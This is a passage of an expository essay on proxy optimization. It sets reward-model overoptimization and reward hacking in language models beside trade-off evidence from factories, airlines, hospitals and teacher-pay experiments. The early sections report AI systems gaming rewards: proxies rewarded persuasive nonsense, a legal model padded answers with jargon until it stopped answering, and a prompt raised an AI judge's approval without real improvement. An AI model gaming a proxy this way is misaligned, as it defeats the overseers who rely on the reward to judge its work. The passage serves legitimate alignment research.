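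The reinforcement learning formula also describes methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a good fit when the true reward is measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones.

### Five explanations and what they predict

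Slack is one of several possible reasons for these curves, and the explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | What happens to the true reward | What should change the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Slack runs out | Rises, then falls as some attribute gets worse | The starting position and the resource budget |
| Selection on ordinary noise | Rises more slowly than the proxy, but never falls | There is no peak |
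| Selection on very large errors | Rises, then returns to where it started | How common very large errors are |
| The reward model fails on unfamiliar answers | Rises, then levels off or falls | The amount and variety of preference data |
| The optimizer finds a rare exploit | Rises, then falls | How rare the exploit is |

A language model's resources might include the maximum length of an answer or the time a reader is willing to spend on it. If running out of such a resource causes the turning point, a model that starts closer to the frontier should usually reach that point sooner, and a model with a larger budget should reach it later. We should also be able to name an attribute that got worse.

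**Ordinary noise.** Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The share of each proxy gain that is real is then

variance of true reward ÷ (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, every extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward, however far the optimization goes. As Gao and colleagues point out, this kind of noise can explain why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but not why it falls.

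If one answer in a thousand gets a score of 1 million by mistake, the average score is about 1,000, even if the other 999 answers are no better than before. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a model can get an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model. It would then behave almost exactly as it did originally.

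Researchers checked two publicly available reward models for heavy tails, using tens of thousands of random strings and ordinary answers. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one of the tests was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best of these in 1% of a model's answers would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Very large errors therefore seem an unlikely explanation for the usual curves, although OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than these two.

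Kwa and colleagues also proved that errors without heavy tails don't cause a fall if they are independent of the true reward. They concluded that the errors in the gold-model experiments must have been related to the true reward, meaning that the answers the proxies overrated most tended to be bad. The remaining three explanations all allow for this.

**Unfamiliar answers.** *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a common view of how this happens. Early in training, the model's answers resemble those the reward model learned from, so high scores usually indicate real quality. Further optimization leads to kinds of answers that were rare in that data, and the reward model's scores for them depend on superficial features.

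A rare exploit can make quality rise and then fall even without any shared resource. Suppose that 89% of a model's answers are plain, with a quality of 0 and a proxy score of 0. Another 10% are good, with a quality of 5 and a proxy score of 5. The last 1% are persuasive nonsense, with a quality of −5 and a proxy score of 10.

| Answers sampled | Chance of returning nonsense | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
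| 1 | 1% | 0.45 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.74 |
| 100 | 63% | −1.34 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | −5.00 |

With a few samples, the system is much more likely to find a good answer than persuasive nonsense, but with many samples it almost always finds both and returns the nonsense. This overlaps with the previous explanation, since a reward model is most likely to overrate the kinds of answers missing from its training data.

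### What the original experiments suggest about slack

In the gold-model experiments, Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which is a rough test of the effect of the starting position. The larger model started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, as we would expect if it had less room to improve. The researchers had thought its gold reward might also peak much earlier, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's. The gap between proxy and gold rewards was also almost the same for both models.

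This is only weak evidence against the slack explanation. A larger model can also write better answers, so its frontier may be further away. KL divergence measures how much behavior has changed, which may have little to do with how much of a resource the model has used. The comparison also included only two sizes of language model.

The amount of preference data had a clearer effect. With the proxy's size fixed, more comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Larger proxies were also more robust, with a smaller β. We would expect all of this if the proxies' mistakes caused the fall.

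Gao and colleagues thought that failures on unfamiliar answers were mainly responsible for the curves. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. They also noted a resemblance to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the proxy ignores some attributes entirely. The length example fits this second account too, because a reader has limited time and a reward model that always favors longer answers ignores brevity.

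The experiments could not test slack very well because of how they defined the true reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes between errors caused by limited data and *misspecification*, where the objective itself differs from what people want. More data can reduce only the first. In a gold-model experiment, the same model labels the data and defines the true reward, so the data specify the objective correctly. A small proxy may still fail to learn about some attribute, but if the gold model ignores brevity, the experiment can't detect a loss of brevity.

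Collecting new data during training might help distinguish the explanations. If unfamiliar answers are the problem, comparisons of the model's latest answers should delay the fall. If a resource has run out, these comparisons should help only by making the proxy reward the attributes it had neglected. Gao and colleagues calculated that replacing the proxy k times at regular intervals would add βd log k to the final gold reward, assuming α and β stayed the same each time, but they did not test this.

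### A scaling law for preference data

Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable true reward grows with the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL divergence the optimizer may use.

If the quality of a model's answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers will be about σ√(2 log n) better than average. Choosing it takes about log n nats, so K nats allow a gain of at most σ√(2K).

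The optimizer also has to know which answer is best. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they reveal nothing about any others. Only a share p of all answers is relevant to a given question, so about 2pM of the compared answers are useful. Combining the two limits gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

If p is 1%, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the second limit on the possible gain only from 2.3σ to 4.2σ. The researchers also proved that an optimizer can come within a constant factor of this limit with well-chosen comparisons.

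The researchers tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions, and the proxies learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons in which the gold model chose between two of those answers. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and found the number of samples at which the gold reward peaked.

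The height of this peak closely followed the square root of log M, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation (R²) across the three proxies. It still explained about 95% to 96% when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. Growth in proportion to √M fitted much worse, explaining only 80% for the smallest proxy. For that proxy, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well as the square root of log M (99.0% compared with 99.2%). The data therefore show clearly that the gains from more comparisons diminish quickly, but are weaker evidence for the exact formula.

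These results support errors from limited data more than slack as the explanation for the curves. The same language model wrote all the answers, so its starting point, its length limit and the range of available answers stayed constant. Only the reward model changed, and the peak rose with more data. If a lack of slack had set the height of the peak, more data could have raised it only by improving how the proxy weighed the attributes.

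However, the law describes how high the true reward can get, not why it later falls. To show what is achievable, Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy that is the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the data. The expected true reward then equals the expected proxy reward, so more optimization never lowers it. This can explain a ceiling, but a decline requires the reward model to systematically overrate bad answers.

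The researchers also increased the number of comparisons by adding new questions, so the amount and variety of the data grew together. They tested only methods that select or reweight existing answers, without training the language model.

### Does the search method matter?

Scott Garrabrant asked whether selecting from random samples is a good model of other kinds of optimization. He suspected that local search, such as gradient descent, would find inputs that raise the proxy but barely raise the true value. If so, results from best-of-n sampling could make a proxy look safer than it would be in training.

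In a small experiment, Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen used a tiny neural network as the true value and trained a second network, the proxy, to imitate it from only 50 examples. They then optimized a million random points, each with 50 steps of gradient-based search on the proxy. The optimized points had lower true values than random points with the same proxy value.

The result reversed when they trained the proxy to match the slope of the true value instead of its level. Gradient-based search follows slopes, so it does well when the proxy's slopes are accurate. So the safer method depends on the kind of errors in the proxy. Neither version of the experiment included a shared resource, so slack can't explain the difference.

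With language models, the comparison is less clear. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce the same gain or loss. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning at first produced less gold reward but later reached a higher peak. This similarity gives some reason to think the results for selection are relevant to training, but Aouad and colleagues' law still needs to be tested there directly.

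### Curves with other shapes

The true reward can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues call this last pattern *reward grokking*. They show that a version of the warehouse robot's correlation rule gives the turning point in *soft best-of-n sampling*, which usually picks a high-scoring answer but sometimes a lower-scoring one. Noise, unfamiliar answers, exploits and trade-offs can all weaken the correlation.

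Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 summaries of a single post and made the proxy accurate for all but the best ones, where it gave better summaries lower scores. The true reward rose and then fell as the number of samples increased, though the researchers did not change the summaries or the model that wrote them. If the proxy is wrong about the top 5% of answers, a best-of-50 system has a 92% chance of choosing from that group.

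They also trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, again using a larger reward model as the true reward. In some cases, the true reward rose and then fell. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best policy was the unchanged original model.

A proxy can also rise while the true reward stays flat. Wahi reports that changing a system's prompt raised the share of its explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt made the system use the judge's preferred vocabulary but did not make it more precise at identifying defects. A change like this could produce a large gain in the proxy without using up any of the system's slack.

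### A legal model that ran out of room

In a study of legal reasoning, a shared resource visibly ran out. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy counted citations, legal jargon and words, but did not measure whether the model answered correctly, or answered at all.

The proxy rose steadily from −0.5 to 1.7. The true reward, which was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, stayed close to zero. But accuracy over all questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, because the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90% to 10.9%.

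Each response could contain at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model had to put its answer at the end. Near the start of training, the average response had 136 tokens, leaving 120 to spare. By the second half of training, the average was 250. The proxy kept rewarding longer responses even when there was no room left, so responses often hit the limit before the model gave its answer.

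The token limit is much like the kitchen's 480 minutes. The usability of the answer is an omitted attribute, and it fell as the optimizer used up the budget. This supports part of the slack account. But the true reward didn't rise at first, because the extra citations and jargon didn't make the answers more accurate.

The decline also began early. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% after 15 of the 476 training steps to 33% after 45. Some responses may already have been reaching the limit while the average was still below it. If so, different responses reached their frontiers at different times, and averaging over them would hide any sudden change.

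Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had only run out of tokens or had also learned to avoid answering. They suggest testing the trained model with a higher token limit. If the answers returned, the limit was what had prevented them. If they didn't, the model had learned a habit that would remain even with plenty of slack.

The true reward stayed flat because of how the researchers scored missing answers. Before training, 50% of responses were correct and 40% were wrong, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards, about 7.2% were correct and 3.7% were wrong, for an average of about 0.04. If a missing answer had counted as much against the model as a wrong one, the true reward would have collapsed. Someone mainly worried about bad legal advice, however, might see little change.

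### Tracking length and quality separately

Length is convenient for testing the slack account because it is easy to measure and longer answers take more of the reader's time. It also strongly affects the scores reward models give. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the apparent improvement from training chat models on human feedback. If the model that supplies the true reward also gives long answers higher scores, some of the initial rise in measured quality may be due only to longer answers.

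A model can lose brevity while it still has slack. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a standard reinforcement learning method doubled a model's average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method with a different reward raised the same model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8 while the average length barely changed, at 1,178 tokens. The paper reports that this method improved quality at least comparably to the standard one. The model therefore had room to improve without writing longer answers, but the standard method lengthened them anyway.

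Controlling length does not always prevent the true reward from falling, either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a correction for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but did not remove over-optimization and might have made it worse. If the loss of brevity had caused the fall, the correction should have helped. Some other attribute may have been getting worse, or the fall may have had nothing to do with a shared resource.

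Several attributes can improve together when the reward covers all of them. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model to write long factual answers, with rewards for accuracy, coverage and general quality and a penalty for length. The accuracy score rose from 0.88 to nearly 0.98, the general quality score rose from 0.1 to 0.8, and the answers covered more facts. The model evidently had slack on all three attributes. But the reward included all three, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to an attribute the reward left out.

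*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) provides the closest match to the slack account. It describes training a language model with a reward that combined the quality of its queries with a penalty for long written reasoning.

| Stage | Quality | Median length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.5% | 52 tokens |
| During training | 72.8% | 6 tokens |
| End of training | 64.8% | 0 tokens |

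At first, the model improved its queries while cutting almost all of its reasoning, so it had slack in both quality and brevity. Removing the last few tokens then lowered quality by 8 percentage points. By the end, 0.2% of responses included any reasoning, down from 72%, and serious failures were more common than before training.

Training on quality alone avoided this decline. Quality peaked at 73.6% and ended at 73.2%, but the median length of the reasoning grew to 62 tokens. The combined reward included quality, so quality wasn't strictly an omitted attribute. But the reward gave too much weight to brevity, as the kitchen owner did to the number of meals when paying for meals plus quality.

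## Do factories, airlines and schools show the two regimes?

Airlines show signs of both regimes. Studies in the United States and Australia found that airlines near the limit of their resources tended to improve one attribute at the expense of another. There is weaker evidence that airlines further from the limit improved several at once. Research on factories seldom finds trade-offs, but its methods would often miss them. In two field experiments in schools, paying teachers for test scores did no visible harm to the attributes that were not rewarded, but it clearly improved them in only one.

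### Do factories have to choose?

In 1969, Skinner, who helped found the study of manufacturing strategy, argued that a factory can't excel at everything. Its machines and layout suit some purposes better than others, so managers must decide which of low cost, quality, reliable delivery and flexibility matter most, and accept weaker results on the rest.

By the 1980s, some manufacturers, many of them Japanese, seemed to be beating their rivals on quality, dependability, speed and cost all at once. Ferdows and De Meyer (1990), in *Lasting Improvements in Manufacturing Performance*, mention a machine tool factory in Britain that offered about four times as many models as its competitors, in a third of the usual time, with no loss of quality. They proposed that capabilities build on one another like the layers of a cone of sand. In their model, a factory should work first on quality, then on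 dependability, then on speed, and then directly on cost, while continuing to improve the earlier ones. They suggest, as an illustration, that a 10% cut in costs might need a 15% improvement in speed, 25% in dependability and 40% in quality.

On this view, pursuing quality lowers costs, since a factory with fewer defects wastes less, but pursuing low costs doesn't improve quality. The gradient formula from the nail factory can't produce this asymmetry, because the dot product of two gradients is the same in either order. For small steps, if pursuing quality lowers costs, then pursuing low costs should raise quality. If the asymmetry is real, it must come from something else, such as what engineers learn about the production process while they look for defects.

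Ferdows and De Meyer tested the trade-off theory with a survey in which 167 large European manufacturers estimated how their own performance had changed between 1985 and 1987. The test covered quality, on-time delivery, the speed of developing new products and cost per unit. 62% of the firms improved on two or more of these four measures, whereas if trade-offs were the rule, most firms that improved at all should have improved on only one.

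If each measure had an even chance of improving, independently of the others, 69% of firms would improve on two or more. The result is evidence against a strict trade-off, but it doesn't show that one improvement helps bring about another.

As Ferdows and De Meyer describe it, the trade-off theory made an exception for firms with slack from a poor layout, obsolete machinery or similar problems, which could improve on several measures at once. They assumed that most firms in their survey had no such slack, because the firms were large and successful. But among the firms that improved on more than one measure, cost and delivery improved more often than quality, which doesn't match the order of the sand cone. They conceded that perhaps most of these firms were just removing slack. If so, the survey didn't test the trade-off theory.

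### Two frontiers for one factory

*On theory in operations management* (Schmenner and Swink, 1998) proposed a theory of performance frontiers that allows both sides to be right. A factory's *operating frontier* is the best it can do with its present equipment and methods. Its *asset frontier* is the best it can do with the same equipment under any methods. The factory can improve several attributes together when its operating frontier is far from its asset frontier, but it faces trade-offs when the two are close.

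The kitchen from earlier could make 60 meals of quality 2, at 8 minutes each. Suppose the cooks spend 2 of those 8 minutes searching badly organized shelves. With tidier shelves, they could make 80 meals of the same quality. Sixty meals is then on the operating frontier, and 80 is on the asset frontier. To make more than 80, the owner would need better equipment or more staff.

Schmenner and Swink have separate terms for the two ways of getting better. Piot-Lepetit (2024) explains in *Data-driven insights into the strategic operations of social enterprises* that *improvement* means removing waste under the existing methods, so that some attributes rise and none falls (a Pareto improvement). *Betterment* means changing the methods so that the operating frontier moves, which involves giving something up along the way. The kitchen might lose a morning's cooking while the cooks rearrange the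 shelves.

To apply the theory, we have to decide what managers are free to change, as well as which attributes to count. A kitchen that makes 60 meals has no slack if the shelves must stay where they are, but plenty if they can be moved. A new target may lead the cooks to move them.

### Airlines and hospitals near their limits

Lapré and Scudder (2004) tested the theory on the ten largest US airlines over 11 years. They used an airline's fleet to represent its assets and estimated how close it was to the asset frontier from how fully it used its seats. According to Piot-Lepetit's summary, airlines close to the frontier faced trade-offs, while airlines far from it could improve on every measure at the same time.

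This design follows the same airlines from year to year, which is an advantage over a survey of different firms. But the sample is small, since ten airlines over 11 years give at most 100 yearly changes. Seat use is also an imperfect sign of slack. An airline with many empty seats may have poor managers, or it may have had a year of weak demand, in which case its results could recover with demand without any change in how it operates.

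Nand and ONeill (2022), in *Examining Strategy Improvements in Hospitals*, applied much the same method to 17 large Australian public hospitals between 2011 and 2016. For each hospital and year, they checked whether the cost of treatment and the rate of a serious bloodstream infection had both improved, both worsened or moved in opposite directions. They left out the years when both worsened, then compared hospitals at different distances from the frontier, using the share of emergency patients treated on time as a sign of closeness. The better-performing hospitals, which were closer to the frontier, showed a trade-off involving cost, while those further away tended to improve on both measures.

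Leaving out the years when cost and infections both got worse makes trade-offs look more common than they are. If the two changed at random, they would move in opposite directions half the time, both improve a quarter of the time and both worsen a quarter of the time. Dropping the last group leaves two thirds of the years looking like trade-offs. So only the difference between hospitals near the frontier and those far from it is informative. On-time treatment is also a flawed measure of closeness, because patients value it and the government had made it a target. A hospital that counts as close to the frontier may have put its resources into speed, which the comparison of cost and infections leaves out.

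Evidence from Australian airlines supports the theory's prediction of trade-offs better than its prediction of joint gains. *Testing an integrated model of operations capabilities* (Nand, Singh and Power, 2013) tracked the country's four major airlines on cost, quality, delivery and flexibility. The airlines appeared to trade these off when their two frontiers were close together, but there was only indirect evidence of joint gains when the gap was large. *Examining trade-offs in the airline industry* (Nand, Singh and Bhattacharya, 2023) studied Australian domestic airlines over ten years and again found trade-offs among the efficient ones.

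The four major airlines also showed signs of joint gains while their asset frontiers were expanding quickly. This differs from using up slack, because new aircraft move the frontier outward, as the new oven did in the kitchen. When the proxy and the true value rise together, an observer therefore has to check whether new equipment has moved the frontier.

Piot-Lepetit's own study examined microfinance institutions, which lend small sums to poor people and try to cover their costs. It found that institutions far from the asset frontier could improve both their financial sustainability and their reach among the poor, while those close to it were more likely to face a trade-off. The method, *data envelopment analysis*, compares each lender with the best performers in the sample and calculates how much it could gain by catching up. The joint gains are therefore mostly estimates rather than observed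 improvements. A lender may look inefficient because it serves remote villages that the best performers avoid.

None of these studies examined an organization optimizing a proxy, because the airlines, hospitals and lenders all had some reason to care about each attribute measured. At best, the studies show where joint gains were available. An organization that cares about only one attribute may not take those gains, as with the hurried cooks.

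### Why research on factories finds so few trade-offs

In *Tradeoffs in Manufacturing?*, Rosenzweig and Easton (2010) combined two decades of research on factories in a meta-analysis. On average, manufacturers did not report trade-offs among quality, delivery, flexibility and cost.

Perhaps most factories have slack. That would fit the evidence for X-inefficiency described earlier, and it would count against Wentworth's view that organizations quickly reach the frontier. But an average can hide the trade-offs the theory predicts. If four factories in five have slack, the average will probably show joint gains even if the fifth can't improve quality without raising its costs.

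A bigger problem is that most of the studies compared different factories at one point in time. *Performance trade-offs in manufacturing plants*, for example, ranked British plants within their industries and found that plants with more consistent quality also tended to deliver more reliably and introduce new products faster. But a well-run plant may be better than a badly run one at everything and still have to sacrifice delivery to improve quality. Rosenzweig and Easton also point out limits of such designs and recommend studies that test for trade-offs more directly.

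The strength of the evidence in the meta-analysis also varied with how researchers defined their variables, which unit they studied and whether they took account of improvement programs being put into practice. Most of these studies would miss the harm if a factory was exhausting its staff, because the list has only four attributes. I would therefore treat the meta-analysis as good evidence that managers seldom notice a trade-off among these four attributes, but weak evidence about how many factories have slack.

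### Paying for one task out of several

Schools come closer to the original problem, because governments and charities often impose a measure on them from outside. Economists usually analyze this with Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model. In it, an employee divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure and reward only some of the results. If the tasks compete for effort, paying for one draws effort away from the others.

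Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, set out a simple version for teachers. A teacher spends t₁ hours on good teaching and t₂ hours on exam drills. Apart from random noise, learning H and test scores P are

H = f₁t₁ + f₂t₂

P = g₁t₁ + g₂t₂.

The employer sees only P and pays a salary plus a bonus b for each unit of P. Most education experts think good teaching improves learning more than drilling does (f₁ > f₂), while drilling improves scores more (g₂ > g₁). In this version, teachers also have a norm for how much effort they owe and feel bad if they fall below it.

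Suppose an hour of good teaching adds 3 points of learning and 1 point to the test score, while an hour of drilling adds 1 point of learning and 2 points to the test score. A diligent teacher starts with 5 hours of good teaching a day, and an idle teacher starts with 2. A bonus leads both to teach well for 3 hours and drill for 2.

| | Good teaching | Drilling | Learning | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
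| Diligent teacher, before | 5 hours | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Idle teacher, before | 2 hours | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Either teacher, after | 3 hours | 2 hours | 11 | 7 |

The bonus raises both teachers' scores. The students of the idle teacher, who has slack, learn more than before, but the diligent teacher's students learn less. Muralidharan and Sundararaman credit Neal (2010) with the point that incentive pay is more likely to do good where teachers normally put in little effort.

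The loss also depends on how much students learn from drilling. If an hour of drilling added 2.5 points of learning instead of 1, learning among the diligent teacher's students would fall only from 15 points to 14.

### Two experiments on teachers' pay

Muralidharan and Sundararaman ran their experiment in 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. They randomly assigned 100 schools to bonuses for individual teachers, 100 to bonuses shared across the school and 100 to no bonus. In the first year, a teacher earned 500 rupees for each percentage point by which average math and language scores rose beyond 5%, so a 15% gain was worth 5,000 rupees. A typical salary was about 8,000 rupees a month.

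After two years, students in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in math and 0.17 higher in language. They also did better in science and social studies, which didn't count toward the bonus. Social Programs That Work, a review of policy experiments, puts those gains at 0.19 and 0.22 standard deviations.

In an earlier version of the study, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2009) reported that students improved on "conceptual" questions as well as textbook exercises. The conceptual questions tested the same skills in an unfamiliar form. Students at every level of initial achievement gained at least 0.1 standard deviations on average, so teachers don't seem to have helped some groups at the expense of others.

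The Kenyan experiment had a narrower effect. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 schools, 50 of which could win prizes for their teachers, such as suits, tea sets and bed linen. The prizes depended on students' average scores in government exams, with very low marks assigned to students who didn't take them. By the second year, schools in the program scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula.

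About two thirds of that came from getting more students to sit the exams. An absent student was counted as scoring about 13 points on average, while the mean score was 38, so each extra candidate added about 25 points to a school's total. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, which added about 1.8 points to a school's average. Better scores among those who took the exams added only about 1 point.

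| After two years | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers absent without incentives | 25% (national survey) | about 20% |
| Reward | Cash for each point gained | Prizes for 24 of 50 schools |
| Size of reward, as a share of yearly pay | about 3% on average | about 2–4% for winners |
| Rewarded tests | +0.27 and +0.17 | +0.14 |
| Unrewarded tests | Better in science and social studies | −0.02 on a separate exam |
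| Main change in teaching | More active teaching in class | More exam preparation sessions |

The Kenyan students did no better than students in comparison schools on the separate exam written by a charity. Teachers did not come to school more often or set more homework, and students were as likely to drop out as before. The gains on the formula disappeared once the prizes stopped.

But these estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the effects on the two exams was not statistically significant. The case for a narrow response therefore relies partly on what teachers did and on the larger gains in multiple-choice questions, where coaching helps most.

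### Did the Indian schools have more slack?

Teachers in both India and Kenya seem to have had plenty of slack, so slack probably doesn't explain the contrast. In India, a national survey found a quarter of teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. In Kenya, observers found teachers missing from class 27% of the time.

Glewwe and colleagues considered whether the absences served some purpose, such as letting teachers tend their farms. They thought this unlikely because such an arrangement would make absences predictable, so that students could stay home too. They found few patterns, and visitors often saw students sitting unsupervised. Some of the free time may have been valuable to the teachers, but much of the students' time was clearly wasted.

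The contrast between the Kenyan and Indian teachers doesn't match the two regimes either. On the frontier, raising the rewarded scores should have made something else worse, but in Kenya the other measured outcomes mostly didn't change. The Kenyan teachers resemble Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's efficient robot, which raises the proxy and leaves the omitted attributes alone while it has slack. The Indian teachers resemble the factory with the oversized mold, where a single change improved several attributes. The Kenyan program did have a cost outside the classroom, since families paid an exam fee of about $2 for each extra candidate.

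The design of the reward better explains some of the difference. Under the Kenyan formula, schools could easily gain points by filling empty seats in the exam room. In India, external teams tested students at their own schools, and only about 7% of students missed the tests in the first year, so there was less to gain from raising attendance. The Kenyan prizes also went to whole schools, typically with 12 teachers, about half of them in the upper grades that took the exams. Sharing a reward may tempt teachers to rely on their colleagues' work, but this would weaken their response without narrowing it. In India, shared bonuses raised scores by 0.15 standard deviations after two years, compared with 0.28 for individual bonuses.

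The tests also differed. The Kenyan government exams were almost entirely multiple choice, which rewards practice at guessing. Fewer than half of the Indian questions were multiple choice, and about 30% were conceptual. In the model's terms, drilling raised Kenyan scores without adding much to learning, while in India the activities that raised scores were closer to good teaching.

Results from the Kenyan charity's own exam fit this explanation. In the first year, that exam was also multiple choice, and the program's estimated effects on it and on the government exam were small and about the same. In the second year, most of its questions required written answers, and the effect was close to zero. By then teachers had also had a year to learn how the prizes worked, so the change in format may not be the only reason.

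The two experiments also measured different omitted attributes. In India, the unrewarded tests covered other subjects. One teacher usually taught every subject to a class, so a teacher who became more active in math lessons may have become more active in science too. In Kenya, the prizes already covered all the main subjects, and the separate exam tested whether students could show their knowledge in another form. A program could easily raise scores on unrewarded tests like India's without raising them on an exam like Kenya's.

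Duration can't explain the difference in the main results, since both sets of results come from the second year. Teachers' expectations might have mattered, because the Kenyan program was originally planned to last only one year, which gave teachers there more reason to prefer quick methods. But the Indian teachers had no guarantee of a second year either.

The experiments differ in too many ways for us to tell these explanations apart, and neither used strong incentives. A bonus worth 3% of a year's pay may be enough to make teachers more active without making them give up anything they value. With larger rewards, the same schools could have reached a point where spending more time on the rewarded subjects meant spending less on the others.

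Evidence of that kind of competition comes from American schools. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, schools had to get enough students past a fixed standard. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) found that teachers concentrated on students near the threshold and relatively neglected those far above or below it. Teachers' attention was the shared resource, and the formula gave schools little reason to direct it to students who would pass or fail regardless. Muralidharan and Sundararaman had this problem in mind when they based the Indian bonus on the average gain of all students.

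## How can one tell which regime a system is in when the omitted attributes can be measured?

It is much easier to show that a system has slack than to show that it has none. A single feasible change that improves one attribute and harms no other proves slack. To prove that a system is on the frontier, we would have to rule out every such change.

We can look for these changes by comparing the system with its peers, calculating the effects of small adjustments, adding resources, or following the system over time. Each method requires measuring the attributes that the proxy leaves out, at least for the length of a study. For example, an inspector could test the strength of a factory's nails for a month, even if the factory's bonus depended only on how many it made.

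### Comparing a system with its peers

Suppose that three bakeries have the same staff, ovens and ingredients. Their weekly output, in hundreds, is:

| Bakery | Loaves | Cakes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

A bakery that worked like A for half the week and like B for the other half would make 600 loaves and 600 cakes. C could therefore expand both outputs by half, so its efficiency is 4/6, or 0.67. Data envelopment analysis, the method used in the study of microfinance lenders, does this calculation for any number of inputs and outputs. It finds the mix of peers that outproduces a unit by the largest proportion without using more inputs, and gives a score of 1 to a unit that no mix can outproduce in this way.

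The same method can estimate how far a unit could cut its inputs without producing less. *CP-Agent* (2026) applies it to AI methods for solving programming problems, with the cost per problem as the input and the share of problems solved on the first attempt as the output. Some of these AI methods were on the frontier with one language model but not with another.

A low score is evidence of slack only if the unit could do what its peers do. Stigler would reply that C's bakers may know less than their peers and so be unable to match them.

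A high score is even less conclusive. Suppose C also bakes 600 pies a week and the other two bake none. No mix of A and B produces any pies, so C is now on the frontier. A single pie would have the same effect, because the method scores each unit with the output weights that give it the highest score, and for C those weights can all be on pies.

*How Hungry is AI?* (2025), which compares language models' abilities with their environmental costs, reduces this problem with a variant called *cross-efficiency*, which scores each model using the weights that suit its peers as well as its own. If the weights count loaves and cakes equally and ignore pies, C's score falls back to 0.67. That correction is sensible if the pies are trivial, but if customers value them, the lower score suggests slack that C may not have.

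A bakery that scores 1 may also have room to improve. If a fourth bakery made 200 loaves and 800 cakes, it would score 1, because no peer makes more cakes. But A makes as many cakes and twice as many loaves. So after calculating the score, the analyst should check whether any output could still rise without another falling.

This method builds the frontier from the best-performing peers, which may fall short of the best possible performance. If all the bakeries waste an hour a day in the same way, A and B will score 1 and still have slack.

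The choice of inputs matters too. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (Yang and Armour, 2026) compared 82 configurations of language models, each a model with its reasoning mode on or off. On test scores and energy use, 21 were on the frontier. The others typically used between 2.6 and 4.8 times as much energy as an alternative that scored at least as well. The most extreme scored 77.6 using 1,307 watt-hours, while another configuration on the same hardware scored 79.5 using 49 watt-hours.

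Someone choosing between these models clearly has slack, but the developers of the wasteful model may not be able to adjust it to use 49 watt-hours. The frontiers also changed when Yang and Armour counted tokens instead of measuring energy. Only 10 of the 25 configurations on the energy frontiers were also on the token frontiers.

Price is a worse measure of resources. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares 318 language models by price and quality, and finds only two on the frontier. The average efficiency was 0.087, which would mean that a typical model cost 11.5 times as much as it should. But the paper attributes the low scores of the leading closed-source companies to premium pricing, not to worse technology. It also uses a version of the method that assumes output rises in proportion to input, so a model that costs 100 times as much needs 100 times the quality to get the same score.

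Luck can distort the frontier as well. If A had an unusually good week, data envelopment analysis treats that week as the standard for everyone else. *Stochastic frontier analysis*, an alternative from econometrics, fits an equation of the form

output = best expected output from the inputs + noise − inefficiency.

The noise can be positive or negative, but the inefficiency can only reduce output. This makes the estimate less sensitive to one lucky bakery. But the analyst has to assume a shape for the frontier and for the noise, and the error from a wrong assumption can look like inefficiency.

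### Looking for an adjustment that improves everything

If engineers know how each setting affects each attribute, they can look for slack without comparing the system with its peers. They calculate the gradient of each attribute and check whether some small adjustment to the settings would raise every attribute.

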